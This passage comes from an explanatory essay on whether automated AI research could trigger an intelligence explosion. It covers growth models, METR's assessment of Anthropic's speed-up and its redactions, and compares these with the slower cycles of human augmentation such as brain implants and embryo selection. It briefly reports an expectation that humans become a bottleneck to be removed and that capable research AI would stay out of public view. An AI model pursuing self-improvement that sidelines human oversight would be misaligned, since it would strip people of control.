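Ord points out that this model describes an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. A company whose AI became ten times as efficient could run ten times as many AI researchers, but they would be no more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

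### Evidence from past software progress

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used past data to estimate whether this feedback would be strong enough. They also use the letter *r*, but here it stands for the returns to software research, which compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

In Jones's equation, if research input and technology have both grown steadily, the returns to research (technology's growth rate divided by research input's) equal *λ*/*β*. The two worked cases would therefore have returns of 1.5 and 0.75, although their growth exponents are 1.2 and 0.8. Returns and growth exponents are easy to confuse because both equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*.

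Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers and conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. On their model, AI that could do all the research might then produce far more advanced AI within months, even without new chips.

However, research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model that gives the two equal weight. If the supply of chips is fixed and only the labour grows, *λ* counts for half as much. The exponent in the first worked case then falls from 1.2 to 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, which is too low for an explosion.

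Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient. If better algorithms increased the effective computing power for experiments as much as they increased effective AI labour, the exponent would return to 1.2. So whether software alone could cause an explosion depends heavily on how much AI researchers could learn from experiments that use little computing power. Naam's figures for OpenAI, where researchers used far more AI but ran few extra experiments, suggest that this is a real limit for now.

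### Generation time

All these equations assume that each gain immediately contributes to further improvement. In practice, a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he shows that this delay makes an asymptote much harder to reach.

If the growth exponent is 2 and *k* and *A* both start at 1, the continuous equation reaches its asymptote after one year. If each cycle instead takes a year and adds *A*<sup>2</sup> at the end, capability goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth. This is much faster than exponential growth, but it has no asymptote, because any period contains only a finite number of cycles and each one adds a finite amount.

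Ord proves that growth of this kind reaches an asymptote if and only if capability rises without limit over successive cycles and generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. He calls the second requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

The size of each gain has surprisingly little effect on whether there is an asymptote. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every cycle multiplies capability by a huge factor. If the times shrink slightly faster, there can be an asymptote even if the gains keep getting smaller.

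In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the research that had been doubling computing speeds at regular intervals. Each doubling would then make the AI work twice as fast and halve the time to the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. The entire infinite series of doublings would take four years.

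Suppose instead that no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test the next system. The results are the same until the fourth doubling:

| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Asymptote | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |

With a minimum doubling time of three months, speed increases 32-fold in four years instead of becoming infinite. After that, it doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This may still be too fast for legislatures to keep up with. If a legislature took two years to pass a law on AI, the systems would be 256 times as fast when it finished as when it started.

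Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. The loops in AI development take very different amounts of time. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, while developing a better way to train a model might take months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord expects an agent that only rewrites its scaffold to run out of improvements quickly, because the model inside stays the same. Faster progress would therefore depend on the slower loops.

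Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote, and Ord considers this the default once the model includes the length of each cycle. A continuous equation can also produce such growth. Suppose AI researchers learn from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. If *A* started at 2 on some scale, with the pace set at 1 per year, it would reach about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, and its growth would have no asymptote.

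### Phases and ceilings

If generation times do have a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work. Generation times fall towards machine speeds, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
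4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This sequence assumes that each cycle improves capability by a fixed percentage. If each cycle only added a fixed amount, growth in the third phase would be linear.

Several things could set the ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their best possible performance long before AI reasons perfectly. Training data might lack important knowledge that people never write down. Ord also allows that an explosion could stall early because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

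Whether augmented humans could catch up with AI depends partly on how far AI improves before it levels off. If it levelled off for decades somewhat above the best human researchers, slow methods of augmentation might eventually close the gap. They would have much less chance if AI first improved by several orders of magnitude.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the feedback loop is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the project.

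METR's headline estimate, a doubling in the pace of improvement, compares progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score based on many tests. The answer varied with the method:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
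| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The figure was lower when METR included other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

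METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI has sped up progress about 1.7 times, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, at some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

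METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so Salvaggio's doubt about skills that no test can check also applies to it.

The speed of improvement also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but Ord notes that a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. General measures of AI have no agreed natural scale, so an index that rises twice as fast need not mean that AI's usefulness or danger is rising twice as fast.

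### What the public cannot check

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks.

A bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or ideas, could stop the feedback from growing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders have to trust METR on this, and METR said that even the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

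METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

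The gap between public and private information had already mattered in August, when Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

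METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical in May 2026, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

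Small differences in measurement matter when the threshold is a speedup of about two times. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated" progress as at least twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

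### Other explanations for the faster progress

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested instead that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because the company benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause of that change.

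Epoch AI, a research group, fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI capability and checked which curves best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

Alternatively, one unusually good model may have made the trend look steeper. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data also fit a jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone could suggest a jump with no lasting change in pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend.

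Those models are good evidence that progress has sped up, but not that AI caused it, since better reasoning training could also produce a lasting change in pace. METR had partly allowed for this by attributing some of the acceleration in late 2025 to other factors. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now mainly responsible, so outsiders cannot tell how well they address nostalgebraist's objection.

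### How much faster researchers are working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more. Cotra explains that capability comes from both better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She estimates two to three times as fast.

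Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra's model above gives them equal weight, so labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that labour would need to speed up ten times today, meaning that researchers would work as if they had ten days for every day that passes. This would help more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

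Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12. If they are right, they are already augmented people in the loosest sense, because they gain this speed from AI tools, including internal models that the public cannot use.

There are good reasons to doubt such reports. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey on AI use it published in May 2026. METR suspects this is because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speed-up as very unlikely when Anthropic first reported one.

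Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made another estimate from the eightfold increase in code per person at Anthropic. He used standard economic models to infer how much more research each person could do, and every model gave a multiplier above two. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but Anthropic's own caveat about the eightfold figure puts that in doubt. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

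### How much of the work AI does

Another kind of evidence is the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, which was 26% in September. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger. But people might hand over the easiest tasks first, in which case the last few per cent would take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

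Tom's Hardware reports two further figures from Anthropic. Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast.

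The training-code test is especially relevant to generation time because faster training would shorten each cycle. It does not show that the next model would train 52 times faster, since engineers have presumably already optimised the code for real training runs. Training is also only part of the cycle, which includes planning the model, gathering its data and testing the result.

### What AI researchers expect

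Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects itself. One professor expected people to then become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them "by all means". Participants disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about what unreleased systems can do, but they may be more inclined to believe that their own work is important.

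Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for themselves and a fifth expected a public release. The main reasons for keeping it private were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce computing power for research. Those who expected a public release pointed to the companies' need for revenue. If the most capable research systems stayed private, the public would have less chance to notice an intelligence explosion early.

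The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, who may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also took place a year before METR's assessment, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

### Why past data cannot settle the question

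In July 2026, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote about a new economic model of recursive self-improvement. It addresses how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. The basic growth equation separates these two effects. A new tool that makes every researcher twice as productive raises *k*, which doubles the pace of progress at any given level of capability. The percentage growth rate keeps rising without further help only if *r*, which represents the strength of the feedback, is above 1. A model can identify which measurements would distinguish a one-time speedup from sustained acceleration, but its forecasts are only as accurate as those measurements.

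METR's assessment compares one year with the period before it. Either a higher *k* or the beginning of an explosion could produce a single increase in pace, so this comparison is not enough to distinguish between them. If the pace doubled again in 2027 without a matching increase in computing power, the case for an explosion would be stronger.

Even perfect records of growth so far would not be conclusive about whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on what happens at every higher level of capability, including levels that no AI system has reached. In Solomonoff's example, the two versions would be identical for more than three and three-quarter years, and would first diverge about six weeks before one of them reached infinity.

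Rising growth rates do not prove that growth will reach an asymptote either. Ord considers a capability that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would always be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote. Growth can also slow after accelerating for a very long time. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the human population had tended to grow faster as it got larger, which would lead to an asymptote if it continued. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

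A growth exponent below 1 over some period is evidence against an explosion, but later discoveries could raise the exponent or shorten the cycles. Even if Naam's low estimate of the feedback in 2026 is correct, the systems of 2028 could produce stronger feedback.

Measurement error makes it harder to tell early on which curve AI progress is following. The three curves in the first table are at 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1 after one year but differ greatly by the fifth. METR's estimates for Anthropic's models alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis.

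Some measures could even reach infinity without an intelligence explosion. METR's time horizon, for example, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. A system that stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task would have an infinite time horizon for those tasks, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

Ord suggests tracking how the growth exponent changes, and how fast and how far generation times fall. This evidence could make an explosion look more or less likely, but people would still have to decide what to do without knowing whether one had begun. They might also face much of the danger without an explosion. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

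## How fast human abilities can be raised

Augmentation has a generation time too. Someone who designs a better brain implant has to test it, get approval, put it in a person and see how it performs before the results can improve the next design. The pace of augmentation therefore depends on how long each round takes and how much it adds to people's abilities. The gain from each round is easy to overestimate, because the most impressive results come from patients regaining an ability that other people already have.

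### Tools, schooling, drugs and stimulation

AI tools have the shortest upgrade cycle, since users can get a new model as soon as a company releases it, often within months of the last one. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. But people keep gains like these only while they have the tool.

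Schooling changes people more permanently. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by about one to five points. No drug has matched that in healthy adults. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses and found that modafinil improved test scores by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On the IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, those gains would be about two and three points, though the tests mostly measured memory, attention and self-control.

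Even these small gains may not carry over to harder problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people the same three drugs and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but their moves were worse and their results did not improve.

Results for electrical stimulation are mixed. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking from a single session of weak current through the scalp. Repeated sessions look more promising. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes on four consecutive days, and the participants' memory for word lists was still better a month later. Electrodes inside the brain may do more. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) replayed patterns of activity associated with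 successful memory in eight epilepsy patients, who then did roughly 35% better on memory tests than without stimulation. But epilepsy often damages memory, and memory usually declines with age, so both groups may have been regaining lost ability.

### What brain implants can do now

Speech implants have produced the most striking results of the past two years. Electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the mouth and throat pick up signals when a person tries to talk, and software turns those signals into text or synthetic speech.

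The most thorough test outside a laboratory involved one man, Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute. When the researchers asked him to read out sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right, from a vocabulary of 125,000. It was less accurate in ordinary conversation, where he rated 79% of his sentences as correct or mostly correct and was able to correct another 13%, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026).

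Harrell produced almost two million words, which at 56 words per minute would take about 580 hours, or 15% of the time he spent using the system. He presumably spent much of the rest listening, thinking or moving the cursor, so a faster speech decoder would have saved him only part of that 15%.

Neuralink announced a higher speed in October 2026. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) reports that a participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. Neuralink had not published a full paper, and it was unclear whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. In 2023, a Stanford patient had already reached 62 words per minute with 23.8% of words wrong, and a patient at the University of California, San Francisco had reached 78. The tests differ, but the results suggest that accuracy has recently improved more than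 speed.

Other patients type by imagining finger movements. The blog Live in the Future describes a man with a spinal cord injury who typed 22 words per minute in the BrainGate2 trial, with 1.6% of words wrong. People his age without paralysis average 27.3 on a smartphone. Neuralink's participants have reached 40, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and the company is aiming for 140, the speed of conversation.

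Two of Neuralink's competitors have reported less progress so far. Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but leaves the electrodes further from the neurons. In a 2021 study by Thomas Oxley and colleagues, its first two patients typed 14 and 20 characters per minute, using an eye tracker to move the cursor. Synchron's later six-person trial in the United States mainly tested safety. Paradromics has put its first permanent implant, with 421 electrodes, into a woman who has difficulty speaking. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* reports that doctors will follow her for six years, but gives no results for how fast she can communicate.

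| Person and method | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Synchron's first two patients, typing | 3–4 | About 7% of clicks |
| BrainGate2 patient, imagined typing | 22 | 1.6% of words |
| Neuralink participants, imagined typing | Up to 40 | Not reported |
| Casey Harrell, attempted speech at home | 56 | Under 1% of words in set tests |
| Neuralink participant, attempted speech | 75 | 5.8% of words |
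| Average typist on a computer keyboard | 52 | |
| Ordinary conversation | About 140 | |

The figure for keyboards comes from an online typing test that Vivek Dhakal and colleagues ran with 168,000 volunteers in 2018. The best speech implants already match that typing speed but are only about half as fast as talking. All of these devices restore lost function, which is enormously valuable to someone who cannot speak or move, but almost anyone else would be slower using them.

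### A cursor faster than a mouse

Only one recent result suggests that an implant can beat normal ability. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a Neuralink participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, which the company says is better than most people without paralysis can do. Tesla North says 8 to 10 bits per second is typical for a mouse.

Researchers usually score tasks like this, in which a person has to select one target from many, with the formula:

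*B = log<sub>2</sub>(N − 1) × (C − E) / t*

*N* is the number of possible targets, *C* and *E* are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct selection would count for ten bits, so a score of 11.32 bits per second would mean about 68 more correct selections than wrong ones per minute.

This is impressive but weak evidence of augmentation. It comes from one person, nobody outside the company has checked it, and laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods. The participants also practice a great deal, whereas most people never train to use a mouse as fast as possible. Someone without paralysis can also type and talk, so an implant slightly better than a mouse would add little. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It website that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat.

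Progress has also been much slower than Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, expected. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit per second within five years. In May 2024, Neuralink had reported 8 bits per second for its first participant. A rise from 8 to 11.32 in 29 months is about 15% a year, and at that pace the record would not reach 100 until the early 2040s. A new device could break the trend. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's implant can transfer over 200 bits per second, but that figure measures the device's capacity in preclinical tests, and no patient has communicated at anything like that rate.

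Healthy people can already say the words that a speech implant decodes, so they would have more use for a device that could read silent thoughts, but decoding these is much harder. Slides by the neuroscientist Frank Willett (2025) give an error rate of 29% for inner speech with a vocabulary of only 50 words. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words*, published in June 2026, describes a decoder that needs no surgery. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours typing in a brain scanner so that software could learn to reconstruct what they typed. Such a decoder might one day help people who can't type, but it gives no obvious advantage to those who can.

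### The limit of ten bits per second

The speed record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant is close to ten bits per second, the rate at which Zheng and Meister think people act and make decisions. If they are right, implants could soon stop getting faster, even with more electrodes.

Besides typing and Rubik's cube contests, "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" looks at memory contests, again dividing the number of bits by the time taken. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in about 2<sup>226</sup> different orders, so memorising the order means taking in 226 bits. One champion did this in just under 13 seconds, or nearly 18 bits per second. This was an exceptional performance after years of practice, but it was still less than twice the paper's estimate of about 10 bits per second for people in general.

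Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye transmit over a billion bits per second, about 100 million times the ten bits per second at which people act. The brain discards nearly all of this. At ten bits per second, a person who lived for a century and never slept would take in about four gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

Much of the dispute is about which differences between actions should count. If a pianist plays five notes a second, counting only which keys she presses gives a much lower rate than also counting how hard and exactly when she presses them. Zheng and Meister include only the differences that matter to the task, but in music many small differences matter. Counting unconscious processes as well would add the constant adjustments that keep her upright on the stool, but those would not help her explain to an AI system what she wanted.

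The choice of method also explains why speech can be estimated at either 12 or 39 bits per second. The higher figure comes from a 2019 study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who measured how hard each syllable was to predict from the one before it. Listeners can also use the rest of the sentence and what they know about the speaker, which makes the next word easier to guess and lowers the rate. At one bit per character, the figure Zheng and Meister use for typing, speech at 140 words per minute carries about 12 bits per second, and Neuralink's 75 words per minute comes to about 6.

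Implants may help settle the argument. If records levelled off at 15 or 20 bits per second while the devices kept improving, that would support Zheng and Meister. They would be wrong if someone could make unpredictable choices at 100 bits per second for minutes at a time. Software that predicts the user's choices would complicate the test. Neuralink has shown a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the predicted target, and a score achieved that way would partly reflect the accuracy of the software's predictions.

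### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection could raise general mental ability, which no implant has yet done for a healthy person. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a laboratory reads their DNA and gives each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

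*G = i × σ × √(r<sup>2</sup>/2)*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and *r*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts. The formula divides by 2 because embryos from the same parents vary only about half as much genetically as unrelated people. The last term, *i*, is how many standard deviations the best of several embryos is likely to be above their average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

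Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used this reasoning in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which the formula gives for a score that predicts half of the variation in IQ. Actual scores have been far less accurate. The table compares Shulman and Bostrom's projections with the same calculation for a score that predicts 5% of it.

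| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's projection | Score that predicts 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues used real genetic data to estimate that selecting embryos for IQ would produce an average gain of about 2.5 points. They also warned that results for individual children would vary widely. In the large families they studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

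Scores have improved since then. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that the company Heliospect was promising clients an average gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, this would require a score that predicted about 13% of differences in IQ between people and worked equally well between siblings. The second condition is hard to meet. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) studied the genetics of education in three million people and found that differences in their score had only a little over half as much effect within families as in the general population, partly because parents pass on advantages as well as genes. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the highest-scoring one may not lead to a birth.

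The larger problem is how long embryo selection takes to have an effect. A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and perhaps finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. Even Erdil, who is sceptical of an imminent intelligence explosion, gives 2040 as his median for full automation, five years before that child would turn 18.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a faster method, in which a laboratory would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryo and use them to create the next set of embryos. This would fit several generations of selection into a few years. They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by up to 65 points. The method does not yet work with human cells. The resulting child would still have to grow up, as would a child whose genes were edited at the embryo stage. Doctors already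 edit the cells of adults to treat conditions such as sickle cell disease, but not to make anyone more intelligent.

### Brain emulation

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so whole brain emulation has no performance figures for people. Progress toward it is easiest to judge from brain maps. In 1986 researchers published a wiring map of the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

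Mapping a whole human brain would also produce a daunting amount of data. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google imaged one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, and the images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger. AI now does much of the work of tracing neurons through such images, so mapping could get much faster. But a map does not show everything that affects how neurons behave, which is why a complete wiring diagram of the worm did not quickly lead to a working emulation.

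Brain emulation would be slow to arrive but might then improve quickly. Once an emulated person was running, engineers could test a change on a copy in hours, without surgery. The development cycle would be closer to that of AI than that of an implant.

### Comparing the cycles

Shorter improvement cycles raise ability faster, even if every cycle brings the same gain. Suppose each cycle raises ability by 10%, whether it produces a new AI system, a new implant or a new generation of children. After *n* cycles, ability is 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times its starting level. In ten years, AI systems with a six-month cycle go through 20 cycles and become about 6.7 times as capable. Implants with a five-year cycle go through two cycles, for a gain of 21%. Genetic changes with a 25-year cycle bring no gain in that time because the first generation is still growing up.

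The last column of the table shows how much each cycle would have to multiply ability to match the machines after ten years.

| Type and length of cycle | Cycles in ten years | Result at 10% per cycle | Needed per cycle to match AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 6 months | 20 | 6.7-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Implant, 5 years | 2 | 1.21-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Implant, 3 years | 3 | 1.33-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Implant, 2 years | 5 | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
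| Implant, 1 year | 10 | 2.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Genetic, 25 years | 0 | No gain yet | Not possible |

The 10% is only illustrative, and no single scale covers cursor speed, IQ and the abilities of an AI system. But five years is a realistic length for an implant cycle. Neuralink began recruiting for its first human trial in September 2023, put in the first implant in January 2024 and had 21 participants by January 2026. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that in November 2026, with more than 30 participants, the company got permission for a pivotal trial, the kind regulators use to decide whether to approve a device. *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (AiSeek, 2026) says that doctors will follow the patients for 24 months, so the trial cannot finish before late 2028, nearly five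 years after the first implant.

Neuralink's software improves faster than this. The company trained a model on 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings, and Antipov reports that some users then needed about ten minutes of recalibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. The rise in cursor speed shows how much software and experience can add between new devices. If it continued at 15% a year, speed would rise about fourfold in ten years, which is not so far behind the machines in the example. But cursor control started below the normal range and has only just reached the top of it. Patients can gain quickly while they are catching up with other people, but they may not keep gaining at that rate afterwards.

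### What AI could shorten

AI could speed up the implant cycle by designing electrodes, simulating how they would behave in tissue, planning trials and analysing the results. Suppose these jobs take two years of the five-year cycle. If AI did them instantly, the cycle would still last three years, and each new implant would have to make people almost twice as capable to match the machines.

AI might also shorten its own cycle. With a three-month cycle, it would improve 45-fold in ten years instead of 6.7-fold. To keep up, even an implant with a one-year cycle would then need to gain 46% each time, more than twice what it needed before.

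Implant surgery takes only hours, and robots could make it quicker and safer. In June 2026 Neuralink inserted electrodes through the brain's protective membrane, without cutting the membrane away, for the first time in its trial. But patients need time to heal, and replacing an implant carries the risks of another operation.

Clinical trials are harder to shorten because some problems take years to appear. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who used an implant at home for seven years. Use began to decline only after six years, and it ended when the brain signals became too weak, although the device still worked. A two-year trial would have missed this. It also takes years to confirm that an implant lasts. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer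 interfaces* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the electrode arrays in 14 people could still detect intended movements, in some cases after more than seven years.

Companies could start developing the next implant before the trial of the current one ended. New devices would come out more often, but designers wouldn't know the long-term effects of the previous one. Regulators might accept this for dying patients. They would have less reason to accept it for healthy volunteers, who have more to lose and less to gain.

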